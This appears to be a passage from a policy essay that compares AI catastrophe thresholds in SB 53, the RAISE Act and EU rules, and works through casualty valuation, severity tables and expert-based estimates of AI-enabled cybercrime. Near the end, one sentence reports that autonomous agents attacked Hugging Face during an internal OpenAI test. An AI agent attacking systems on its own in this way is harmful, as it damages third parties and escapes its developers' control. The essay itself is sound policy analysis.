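| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, FRONTIER Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | About $20 million |
| RAISE Act as first passed, SB 3444 | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | $10 million |
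| AI Kill Switch Act | At least 10 killed | $100 million | $10 million |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | One injured | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| EU rules under NIS2 | One killed or considerably harmed | More than €500,000 | €500,000 |

OpenAI's rate is very imprecise because its thresholds are "thousands" of people and "hundreds of billions" of dollars. The rate is about $22 million per casualty if those mean 9,000 people and $200 billion, but $450 million if they mean 2,000 people and $900 billion.

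The AI laws' rates of $10 million and $20 million look reasonable for deaths, since they lie on either side of the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million. But most of these texts count a serious injury as equal to a death, while the department values it at about a tenth as much. SB 53's casualty threshold is met when 51 people are killed or seriously injured, which at the department's values comes to $724 million if they all die and $76 million if they are all seriously injured. Reaching $1 billion would take 71 deaths or 671 serious injuries.

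By this standard, the first version of New York's RAISE Act valued deaths too low and serious injuries too high. A hundred deaths would be worth $1.42 billion, and a hundred serious injuries $149 million. The casualty and money thresholds would be equal only for a mixture of about 67 deaths and 33 serious injuries.

These comparisons also change as the department's VSL rises with prices and incomes. The VSL was $9.1 million for 2012, and if it keeps growing at the same pace, it will pass $20 million in about 2035. If SB 53's figures are still unchanged then, the law will weight deaths less heavily than the department does, whereas it now weights them more heavily.

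### Whether an "or" sets a price

SB 53's thresholds can cover a smaller harm and exclude a larger one, as measured in dollars. An autonomous cyberattack that seriously injures 51 people meets the definition, with injuries valued at $76 million, but one that destroys $900 million of equipment and injures nobody does not. Medical bills and lost wages are unlikely to make up the difference, because they would have to average about $16 million per victim. The earlier example of an attack with 45 deaths and $900 million of damage totals $1.54 billion but meets neither threshold.

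This is absurd if the drafters meant 50 casualties and $1 billion to be equivalent, but perhaps they didn't. SB 53 joins the two thresholds with "or", so more of one harm can't make up for a shortfall in the other, and the thresholds don't reveal a rate of exchange between them. They would if SB 53 counted each casualty as one-fiftieth of a catastrophe and each $20 million of damage as another fiftieth. Then 30 casualties and $500 million would be enough, and the drafters would have endorsed a figure of $20 million per casualty.

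The older laws support this reading. Congress, in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the European Commission both wanted any injury or death to count and needed a separate minimum for purely financial losses. Congress surely did not think that an injury was worth $5,000, or the Commission that a death was worth €500,000. New York's rate doubled from $10 million to $20 million per death when the legislature adopted California's definition in March 2026, but it seems unlikely that legislators had come to value a life twice as highly as they did the previous year.

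There are still reasonable arguments for deliberately giving casualties more weight. Insurance can replace a warehouse but not a person. People who take a risky job for higher pay have at least some choice about the risk, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted attack never accepted the risk and received nothing for it. If a model injures 51 people, that is also evidence that it can cause physical harm, and with worse luck the same event might have killed thousands. A legislator who cares more about the next event than the last one could reasonably be more alarmed by 51 injuries than by an expensive failure that hurt no one.

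Deaths and serious injuries probably count equally because a combined count is convenient. In the first hours after an attack, nobody knows which of the injured will survive, and a combined count avoids reclassifying the event every time a patient dies. That is a good reason for emergency reports, but a weaker one for SB 53's planning duty, where the developer is forecasting harm before anyone has been injured.

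The drafting history fits the idea of two separate triggers better than that of a deliberate price, but the rule still ranks events, whether or not anyone intended it to. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model if 51 serious injuries were imminent, but not if the only imminent harm were $900 million in damage. Legislators who dislike that result could set separate figures for deaths and injuries, or use the adding rule above, which would also cover the attack with 45 deaths and $900 million in damage. The adding rule's political drawback is that someone would have to defend the $20 million figure in public. Arnold & Porter suggest that Congress kept such comparisons out of the Clean Air Act partly because people recoil from putting a price on life.

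*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) translates AI companies' cyber thresholds into expected harm and lists the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life as a benchmark alongside SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It uses a separate unit of harm for each domain, so a company can compare two hacking risks without putting a price on a life. The company needs an exchange rate between the units once it has to choose between spending on cybersecurity and spending on biosecurity.

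### Where the VSL stops working

The FRONTIER Act's test weighs a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, which would be hard to do without converting deaths into money in some way. Suppose a model would bring $5 billion in benefits and has a 1-in-50 chance of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 Americans. The expected toll is 200 deaths, or $2.84 billion at the department's VSL. That is less than the benefits, so the model passes. Many people would find that conclusion appalling, which raises the question of which step went wrong.

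A VSL is usually said to hold only for small risks. The EPA's rules typically change a person's chance of dying by at most 1 in 1,000 a year. A person who would pay $1,300 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk can't pay $1.3 million to remove a 1-in-10 risk, and might refuse any sum in exchange for certain death. The risk in this example is small enough for each person. Spread over 340 million Americans, it is about 1 in 1.7 million, worth about $8 per person at the standard rate.

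Unlike the victims of ordinary road accidents, the 10,000 would die together. Some regulators give large accidents extra weight for that reason. Dutch guidance on hazardous sites has said that an accident that kills ten times as many people should be a hundred times rarer, which makes each death in the larger accident count ten times as much. A sum of separate deaths also leaves out the other harm a disaster can do, such as overwhelming hospitals, destroying a community and causing a panic that does further damage.

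Members of the public may not share that preference for preventing many deaths in one accident over the same number of separate deaths. In the 1990s, the economists Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes surveyed people about safety on the London Underground. Respondents wanted more spent per life saved there than on the roads, mainly because passengers have little control over the danger. The number of people who might die in one accident had little effect on their answers. Giving large accidents extra weight also raises an ethical problem, because money that prevents one disaster with 100 deaths could perhaps have prevented 150 separate deaths. The case for extra weight seems weak at 51 casualties, which a large city's hospitals could probably treat, and much stronger at the thousands in OpenAI's framework.

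The example is also troubling because the people who gain are not the people who die. The EPA acknowledges that comparing total benefits with total costs ignores who gains and who loses. A VSL is based on the trades people make between their own money and their own safety, and it does not entitle a company to make those trades for them.

Income raises a similar problem, because poorer people can pay less for safety. The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* finds average values of about $1 million in low- and middle-income countries and $7.1 million to $8.5 million in OECD and high-income countries. Its analysis covers 277 studies and more than 4,000 estimates, according to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition. The difference in values reflects what people can afford, not how much their deaths matter. US agencies avoid the issue domestically by using one figure for everyone.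 In *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026) recommend that analysts also show how benefits and costs fall on different populations.

People anywhere in the world can use the same AI model. If officials converted deaths into money using each country's VSL, $1 billion would equal about 71 deaths in the United States and about 1,000 in a country where the VSL is $1 million. A casualty count treats the two populations equally, but the $1 billion property threshold in SB 53's definition does not, because an attack has to destroy far more homes to reach it in a poor district than in a rich one.

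### Catastrophes too large to pay for

At $14.2 million per death, the deaths of everyone in the United States would amount to a loss of $4.8 quadrillion, about 160 times the country's annual output. This figure has no meaning as compensation, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

Economists can still ask how much people should spend in advance to reduce a risk, as Charles Jones of Stanford University does in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per person. Jones also compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

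A large danger does not by itself justify large spending, since the money might achieve nothing. Jones builds a model in which how much to spend also depends on how much spending reduces the risk. In this model, spending at least 1% of national output a year can be worthwhile even if people care nothing for future generations. The result depends on guesses about the size of the risk and how much the money would reduce it. A 1% personal risk is also ten times the largest that EPA rules usually address. Still, the model shows that one can take the VSL seriously and conclude that society is spending far too little.

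Courts can't make a company pay more than it has, so a developer with $50 billion in assets has no more to lose in court from killing a million people than from killing 10,000. Gabriel Weil, one of the law professors who criticized SB 3444, proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked a disaster too large to compensate, the court should add punitive damages for that risk.

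Suppose a model causes a $20 million accident, and the evidence shows that releasing it also carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people. That risk equals 100 expected deaths, or $1.42 billion at $14.2 million per death. If only one such release in ten leads to an accident that reaches court, the damages in that case would have to be $14.2 billion for the developer to bear the full expected cost.

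The proposal would give companies a reason to care about harms far above any statutory threshold, and they would start paying after a modest accident, while they could still change course. Its weakness is the evidence it needs, because a jury would have to settle on a probability of 1 in 10,000 when experts might disagree by a factor of a hundred, and multiply it by a VSL that economists derived from much smaller risks. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that awards more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. An award of $14.2 billion would be 710 times the compensation, so Weil's approach would probably need new legislation, and perhaps a change in the Court's view of the purpose of punitive damages.

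## Ranking harms that have no agreed price

California's vetoed SB 1047 could have covered harms that nobody knows how to count in casualties or dollars. Besides mass casualties and $500 million in damage, its definition of critical harm included "other grave harms to public safety and security" of "comparable severity". SB 53 has no such clause. If an unsupervised model broke into a state's voting system and put the losing candidate in office, the cause would be a cyberattack, which SB 53 lists. But nobody would be hurt, and replacing the voting machines would probably cost far less than $1 billion, so the harm would fall below both thresholds. The theft of 30 million medical records might too, since the hospitals would still have the records.

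### Comparable in cost or in kind

"Comparable severity" could refer to a harm's size alone or to its type as well. If it means only size, anything about as bad as $500 million in damage would count, and a court would have to decide whether a rigged election was that bad. If it also means type, the harm would have to resemble those in the list, which involve weapons, cyberattacks and crimes by autonomous models. Courts often read general words at the end of a list as covering only things like those already listed, and the words "public safety and security" also support that narrower reading. An attack on an election might still qualify as a threat to security, but unfair hiring on a huge scale probably wouldn't.

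In the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* (2024), one reader thought that courts could easily stretch the phrase "comparable severity" to cover sexual deepfakes, and another offered to bet that they wouldn't. The first reader has a point if severity is measured in dollars, because lawsuits, therapy and lost earnings could pass $500 million with enough victims, but the second is probably right if the harms have to be similar in kind.

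The residual clause would also have filled a gap that looks accidental. SB 1047 counted an attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon only if it caused mass casualties, however much damage it did to property. A radiological bomb that hurt nobody but made a business district unusable, at a cost of $3 billion, would therefore have counted only under the residual clause. One would expect the bill's $500 million threshold to apply to weapons too, and the legal blog Inside Global Tech summarized the bill as if it did. SB 53 closed the gap by applying both its casualty and dollar thresholds to every listed cause.

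An earlier version of SB 1047 defined hazardous model abilities partly through a clause covering "other comparably severe threats", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. A developer would have had to interpret that clause before release, without a court ruling as a guide. A later version of the bill would have created a Board of Frontier Models to approve yearly regulations. Guidance from such a board on which threats were comparably severe could have made the clause much easier to apply.

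Legislators most likely left the clause out of SB 53 because they wanted a definition developers could apply themselves. The California State Assembly's analysis describes amendments that narrowed several definitions, merged the term "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk", and exempted falls in the value of equity. An open-ended category would have worked against those changes.

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) argue that definitions limited to weapons, cyberattacks and similar dangers leave out too much. Their first draft covered only malicious uses of advanced capabilities. After workshops with outside experts, they broadened it to include slower damage, such as large-scale discrimination and the decline of democratic norms. Their definition of intolerable risk now includes severe harm to human rights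 and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms".

Raman and colleagues are right that such harms can be severe without killing anyone. But almost every change in social norms is unwelcome to somebody, so a regulator applying that last phrase would need to decide whose objections counted. They don't offer a standard severity scale, and recommend that governments, companies and other groups set thresholds together.

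### How a severity table works

Emergency planners use severity tables, which fall between a fixed number and an open phrase. ARow for each grade of seriousness crosses a column for each kind of harm. An oil spill and a train crash get the same grade if the descriptions that fit them are in the same row. People using the table don't have to decide how many dead seabirds equal one dead passenger, though whoever wrote the rows has in effect made some such comparison.

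China's 2007 regulation on workplace accidents has a simple table of this kind. An accident gets the highest grade that its deaths, serious injuries or direct economic loss would justify. The grade determines which level of government investigates, from the county up to the State Council. The last two columns below show the minimum loss for each grade divided by the minimum number of deaths or serious injuries.

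| Grade | Deaths | Serious injuries | Direct loss (yuan) | Yuan per death | Yuan per serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Under 3 | Under 10 | Under 10 million | – | – |
| Relatively serious | 3–9 | 10–49 | 10 million to under 50 million | 3.3 million | 1 million |
| Major | 10–29 | 50–99 | 50 million to under 100 million | 5 million | 1 million |
| Especially serious | 30 or more | 100 or more | 100 million or more | 3.3 million | 1 million |

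The implied value of a death is about $470,000 in two of the grades and $700,000 in the grade between them. The difference is probably an unintended result of using round numbers, as in China's cyber-incident grades. A serious injury counts as 20% to 30% of a death, a smaller share than in SB 53 but a larger one than in the US Department of Transportation's figures.

The British table covers many more kinds of harm. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) scores each emergency from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions: human welfare, public behavior, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. It gives these example bands for deaths, casualties and cost. The last column, added here, shows the implied value of a death, again calculated from the bottom of each band.

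| Level | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost | Pounds per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds | 1 million |
| 2 | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions | 1.1 million |
| 3 | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions | 2.4 million |
| 4 | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions | 5 million |
| 5 | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 | Tens of billions | 10 million |

The casualty bands overlap slightly in the original. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) repeats the same figures, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the middle band was unchanged in 2026.

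From one level to the next, deaths rise about fivefold and costs tenfold, so from level 2 upwards the implied value of a death roughly doubles each time. If the scale is taken literally, a death in a disaster that kills 1,001 people is worth ten times as much money as a death in an accident that kills one. Some regulators give large accidents extra weight, but this pattern more likely comes from fitting very different emergencies onto five levels.

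Both of SB 53's thresholds fall in the British level 3. Fifty-one deaths are within the band of 41 to 200, and $1 billion is several hundred million pounds. The British table therefore gives some support to California's pairing of the two figures, at least for deaths, though 51 serious injuries reach only level 2. The register calls an overall impact of 3 "moderate", so it could rate an event as moderate that California law treats as catastrophic. Its higher levels are needed for pandemics and national blackouts.

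The British method also has a minimum probability, which SB 53 lacks. The classified assessment behind the register generally requires evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year, according to a description published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). For an attack, it is enough to have credible evidence that somebody intends and is able to carry it out, and that the country is vulnerable.

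### An election on the same scale as a flood

In July 2026 the British government added interference in the democratic process to its National Risk Register (Cabinet Office, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, 2026). The entry covers attacks on election infrastructure, intimidation of voters and candidates, and leaks of hacked information, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Even if nobody dies, officials can score such interference for its effects on public behavior, security and the country's international standing, without putting a price on a vote.

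The UK government's 2025 risk register classes slower harms, such as disinformation and the effects of AI, as "chronic" risks. Officials assess these separately because the usual estimates of probability and impact work less well for them. They can therefore score a sudden attack on an election from 1 to 5, but not a gradual loss of trust in elections.

Scores can also change a lot when officials review the evidence. In the 2025 register, water supply failure had an impact score of 1, the lowest. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) raised it to 5, the highest, after further analysis found much greater effects on essential services. In the money column, that would be equivalent to a rise from millions of pounds to tens of billions.

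A planner would prefer to have such a revision. It would be more troubling under a law like the FRONTIER Act, where the finding could allow the government to suspend a model. The company would have a strong reason to dispute the score, and a court would have to decide which of the two analyses was right.

### Highest score, count or sum

A severity table also needs a rule for events that cause several kinds of harm. In the 2023 and 2025 registers, officials combine the seven scores into one, but the published method gives no formula. The UK government's 2026 guide describes the impact score as "driven by the most severe consequences", which suggests that the highest scores matter most.

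Whether an attack qualifies can depend on how its harms are combined. Suppose an autonomous cyberattack kills 40 people, seriously injures no one, and destroys $900 million of property. The deaths are 0.8 of SB 53's casualty threshold, and the damage is 0.9 of its money threshold. SB 53 in effect uses the higher score, which must be above 1, so the attack doesn't qualify. If the scores were added, the total would be 1.7 and the attack would qualify.

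The third possibility is a count, which requires an event to reach several lower thresholds. The EU's rules for financial firms, DORA, use a version of this. The table below applies the three rules to the same attack and two others. For the count, the assumed thresholds are 25 casualties and $500 million in damage, and an event must reach both.

| Event | Highest single score | Count | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
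| 40 deaths, $900 million | Does not qualify | Qualifies | Qualifies (1.7) |
| 200 deaths, no property damage | Qualifies | Does not qualify | Qualifies (4.0) |
| 26 deaths, $500 million | Does not qualify | Qualifies | Qualifies (1.02) |

The count gives an absurd result for the second event, so a legislature that used it would need an exception for very high scores in one column. The count also ignores how far an event exceeds each threshold. But it suits a quick decision about whether to file a report, because people often know that a harm is large before they know how large.

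The sum avoids both problems but makes the law broader, as the third event shows. Legislators could cover the first event but not the third by keeping SB 53's two tests and adding another for events whose sum is above 1.5. Fifty-one deaths would still be enough to qualify without any property damage.

Adding casualties to monetary losses is riskier when those losses include more than property. If they included medical bills and lost wages, the same injury would be counted twice, once as a casualty and again as a monetary loss. SB 53 mostly avoids this because its monetary threshold counts only damage to or loss of property.

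Adding the level numbers from a table like Britain's is also a mistake, because each level stands for several times as much harm as the one below it. An attack with 100 deaths and £300 million in costs scores 3 in each column, for a total of 6. One with 5,000 deaths and £3 million in costs scores 5 and 1, which also makes 6. Planners have to turn the levels back into quantities before adding them.

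Switzerland's national risk analysis compares unlike harms by converting every kind of damage into francs, including damage that has no market price. The totals are easy to compare but depend on the prices the analysts choose. The Dutch government's 2009 method converted scores into numbers and calculated their weighted sum, then repeated the calculation with different weights to see whether the ranking of risks changed.

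The Dutch check would be useful to legislators. Suppose one attack exposes 20 million medical records and destroys $800 million of property, while another exposes 5 million records and destroys $200 million. The first is worse whatever a record is worth. The weights matter only when one event is worse on one measure and better on another, and the check shows how often that happens.

### The EU's list of serious incidents

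The EU's AI Act sets no casualty or dollar threshold for a "serious incident". An incident or malfunction qualifies if it directly or indirectly leads to any of these: a single death or serious harm to a person's health; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment, including ecosystems that nobody owns.

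The item on fundamental rights has no minimum, unlike the other items, which require serious harm or disruption, or a death. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so the theft of 30 million medical records would probably qualify if it resulted from a breach of the data-protection rules. On a literal reading, a breach of those rules that exposed one person's address would also qualify.

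In draft guidance published in September 2025, the European Commission gave examples including a recruitment system that discriminates by ethnicity or gender. Such a fault would affect many applicants, which suggests the Commission was thinking of patterns rather than single errors. The Commission also took a broad view of indirect harm. If a system misreads a medical scan and a doctor gives the wrong treatment as a result, the patient's injury can count as indirect harm.

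A rigged election is harder to classify because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the right to vote only in European Parliament and municipal elections. A rigged national election might need a different legal basis, such as a breach of data-protection rules during the campaign. The list is broader than SB 53's definition, but it still depends on finding a law that the incident violated.

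The EU ranks these harms by how soon a developer must report them. Under its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a developer has two days to make a first report about a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It has ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. The time starts when the developer learns that its model was involved.

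The order of these reporting deadlines makes more sense as a judgement about what a quick report can achieve than as a ranking of how bad the harms are, since it puts a power cut ahead of a death. Officials who hear about a failing power grid within two days may be able to stop the failure from spreading, but they can't help somebody who has already died. They may still be able to protect other users from the same fault, which is a good reason for a shorter deadline after a death than after most injuries.

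Legislators can rank harms this way without agreeing on what any of them is worth. The ranking works for reports because a report takes little effort and every harm on the list is eventually reported. It would help much less in deciding whether to suspend a useful model, because officials would have to judge whether the harm was bad enough to justify losing the model's benefits.

### Whether unlike harms can be compared

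Philosophers call two harms incommensurable if no common unit measures both, and incomparable if neither is worse and they aren't equally bad. Incommensurable harms can still be comparable. For example, a nuclear war is worse than a leaked password, even though no common unit measures both.

Harms are harder to rank when they are closer in severity. Suppose a legislator thinks that a leak of 10 million medical records is neither worse nor less bad than $1 billion in property damage. If the two were equally bad, raising the damage to $1.01 billion would make it worse than the leak. Most people wouldn't think the extra $10 million made that difference, so the two don't seem to be equally bad.

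Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, concluded from cases like this that some options are incomparable. Ruth Chang, in "The Possibility of Parity" (2002), argues that they are comparable in a fourth way, besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". Her argument can be applied to the leak. A leak of ten records is clearly less bad than $1 billion in damage. If the leak grows in small steps to 10 million records, it is hard to believe that any one step could make the two harms incomparable, so the large leak must be comparable with the damage too.

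The weak point is the assumption about small steps, because adding grains of sand one at a time can make a heap even though no single grain seems to matter. John Broome has argued that such cases involve vagueness, and that it may be indeterminate which option is better.

For a legislator, Chang's view and Broome's have similar consequences. Within some range of record counts, perhaps 2 million to 50 million, no figure is clearly the wrong match for $1 billion. The legislature can choose a number in that range for practical reasons, such as being easy to verify, but choosing 500 or 5 billion records would still be a mistake. Raz's view allows much the same choice but gives less reason to call the result a ranking.

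Elizabeth Anderson raises a deeper objection in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), arguing that goods differ in how people should value them, as well as in how much. People properly value a warehouse for its use, but they owe other people respect, which a sum of money doesn't express. If somebody stole an election and then paid each voter $500, the payment wouldn't restore what voters had lost, even if they all would have sold their votes for less.

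On Anderson's view, legislators should write a separate test for each kind of harm and defend each test in public debate. The CFAA is built somewhat like this. But even with separate tests, an office with ten investigators has to choose between investigating a hacked voting system and a contaminated reservoir. Anderson could reply that the office can have a good reason for its choice, such as that one harm is still spreading, without measuring both harms in one unit.

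The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts part of this. In "Incommensurability and Valuation in Law" (1994), he agreed that forcing different goods onto one scale can misdescribe them, and that law partly expresses how a society thinks they should be valued. But he has since run the White House office that reviews federal regulations and become a leading defender of cost-benefit analysis. When officials can't put a price on a benefit, he recommends that they work out how large it would have to be to justify the cost.

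Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and reduces the annual chance of a leak of 10 million medical records from 2% to 1%. It is worth the money if preventing the leak is worth at least $2 billion, or $200 per record. Legislators then only need to judge whether protecting a record is worth more or less than $200. The calculation settles the question if they think the value is probably far above $200, but it helps little if they think the value is close to $200.

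Sunstein also observed that people can often agree on a particular result while disagreeing about the principle behind it. That may be the best practical argument for a severity table. Two committee members might agree to put a stolen election in the same row as 51 deaths, one because she fears the violence that could follow and the other because he thinks the theft itself is that serious. They would find it much harder to agree on a price per vote.

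## Estimating harm before it happens

Most AI harm thresholds apply before anything has gone wrong, so someone has to forecast the harm. The usual measure is expected harm, the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. For attacks that people carry out with a model's help, an analyst multiplies three figures for each kind of attack: the number of attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the average harm from a success. The analyst then adds up the results and subtracts the same total for a world without AI to get the harm that AI adds.

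The table below uses invented figures for two kinds of attack.

| Attack | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware against small firms, without AI | 1,000 | 5% | $200,000 | $10 million |
| Ransomware against small firms, with AI | 1,500 | 6% | $200,000 | $18 million |
| Sabotage of a power company, without AI | 2 | 1% | $500 million | $10 million |
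| Sabotage of a power company, with AI | 3 | 2% | $500 million | $30 million |

The total rises from $20 million to $48 million, so AI adds $28 million a year. Sabotage accounts for $20 million of the increase, although AI adds only one attempt a year. The $48 million is an average that no single year would match, because most years would have no successful sabotage and about one in 17 would have a $500 million loss.

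The estimate also depends on the baseline the analyst chooses. If a rival already sells an equally capable model, a developer could claim that its own model adds almost no risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warn that if companies also count the models they expect rivals to release, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. They also recommend stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

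### Limits on risk

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set limits on risk, covering both severity and likelihood. A company might require, for example, that a model not raise the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Companies would use these limits to help set their capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model, because capabilities are much easier to test than risks.

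This would help a company treat hacking and biological weapons consistently. Setting the limit in advance would also make it harder to decide after seeing the results that the risk was acceptable. But the limit gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate stages of an attack, so that nobody estimates the total. That would make it harder for an assessor to aim for a convenient answer, though the company could still influence the total by choosing the stages and the assessors.

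### Asking experts for the missing numbers

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps for producing such estimates. Analysts choose attack scenarios, break each one into quantities that can be estimated, and estimate their values for attacks made without AI. They then pick indicators of a model's ability, usually benchmark tasks, and ask experts how each quantity would change at different levels of ability. Finally, a computer combines the estimates.

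An expert might be asked to suppose that a certain coding task is the hardest a model can solve, and to estimate how likely a criminal gang with that model would be to develop a certain kind of malware. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. The experts discuss their answers and then revise them. A computer then repeatedly draws values from the ranges, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, to produce an estimate such as a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage a year.

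The researchers tested whether a reviewer would notice bad figures by secretly falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one reviewer, in a field with plenty of data.

Finding enough experts is difficult. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that US nuclear regulators use expert estimates successfully, but that few people know both AI and a field such as virology. A single risk model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work. For the companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine experts estimated the effect of AI. Anterola and colleagues report that these experts covered only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses.

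Murray and colleagues therefore also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Its estimates differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points when it worked from two benchmarks of similar skills, but this consistency does not show that they were accurate, and they closely matched only one of two groups of human experts. Some participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried that nobody had validated simulated experts against real outcomes, although there was also strong interest in testing them as a substitute for human experts, who are scarce and expensive.

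For harm thresholds, the method's most serious weakness is its treatment of extreme events. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average, not how much worse than average an attack could be. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this probably underestimates total harm when a few disasters cause much of it, and recommend modeling such disasters separately. The experts also estimate how many more criminals AI would attract, but the calculation doesn't link that number to the overall chance of success, even though a higher chance would probably attract more attempts.

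Still, numerical estimates make it possible to find mistakes. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in cybercrime losses and losses stay flat, researchers know the model needs fixing. They would learn much less from a prediction that losses would rise "significantly".

### From company wording to $67.9 billion

In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues used this approach to compare the companies' cyber thresholds. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to expected harm, while OpenAI's describes abilities, so a model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google's. Some companies put a number on one part of the problem, such as the AI company Magic, which refers to a tenfold cut in the cost of attacks, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). But cheaper attacks could lead to many more attempts or only a few more, and the threshold doesn't specify a success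 rate or the harm per attack.

Anterola and colleagues put different thresholds on one scale by estimating how much harm a model with given abilities would add in a year. Most of their inputs are their own illustrative values, and they warn against using them for release decisions without independent validation.

One worked example divides a published estimate of $500 billion in yearly cybercrime damage among ten kinds of attack. For phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up their passwords, it assumes 80 million attempts, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, or $80 billion in total. It then assumes that anyone can use Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, through a public API, an interface that lets customers' software use a model, and that criminals make 16 million more phishing attempts as a result. If 12% of those extra attempts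 succeed, they would add $19.2 billion in harm.

For ransomware and data theft against large companies, the researchers assume that 60% of the extra attempts succeed, because the model completed six of ten runs of a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. The estimated added harm from all ten kinds of attack is $67.9 billion a year.

The researchers then multiply this figure by a number that depends on who can use the model. The multiplier is 1 for public API access. It is 2 for downloadable weights, because users can remove the safeguards and build the model into their own tools. For access limited to vetted customers, it ranges from 0.001 for unskilled criminals to 0.09 for the most capable states, which can pose as legitimate users. The last three columns show the added harm in billions of dollars for three estimates of yearly cybercrime damage.

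| Access | Multiplier | $100 billion | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Public API | 1 | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| API with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| Vetted customers | 0.001–0.09 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Internal use | About 0 | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 |

Anterola and colleagues compare these results with the $1 billion threshold in SB 53. The estimates for public access are above it in every column and those for vetted access are below it, but the vetted-access result follows almost directly from the multipliers, which nobody has measured. Vetting would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to bring the central estimate below $1 billion. The researchers present that percentage as a target for auditors to check, along with how often impostors pass identity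 checks and how often users get around the safeguards.

The near-zero figure for internal use looks too low because it covers people misusing or stealing a model, but not a model that acts on its own. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were in an internal OpenAI test.

### How far the estimate can move

About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from the two least skilled groups of attackers, through scams, common malware and ransomware against smaller businesses. These are also the attacks that defenders are best placed to stop with AI, but the central estimate assumes that defensive AI prevents none of this harm. Preventing half of the added harm from these groups would reduce the total to $43.1 billion, and preventing all of it would reduce the total to $18.25 billion.

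The 60% success rate against large companies is also doubtful. When the researchers multiply estimates for each stage of such an attack, they get 8.4%, about a seventh as much, and they don't resolve the discrepancy. Using the lower rate would reduce the total only to about $52 billion, because most of the harm doesn't come from attacks on large companies.

The researchers conclude that harm from public access stays above $1 billion across the whole range of cybercrime estimates, which is true when one assumption changes at a time but not always when several change together. With the 8.4% success rate and perfect defense against the less skilled attackers, about $2.8 billion of harm would remain. Starting from $100 billion of cybercrime instead of $500 billion would reduce that to about $0.6 billion. Perfect defense is unrealistic, but the conclusion is less secure than it first appears.

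The calculation applies the higher success rate only to the extra phishing attempts. If AI also raised existing phishers' success rate from 10% to 12%, phishing alone would add $35.2 billion to the total instead of $19.2 billion.

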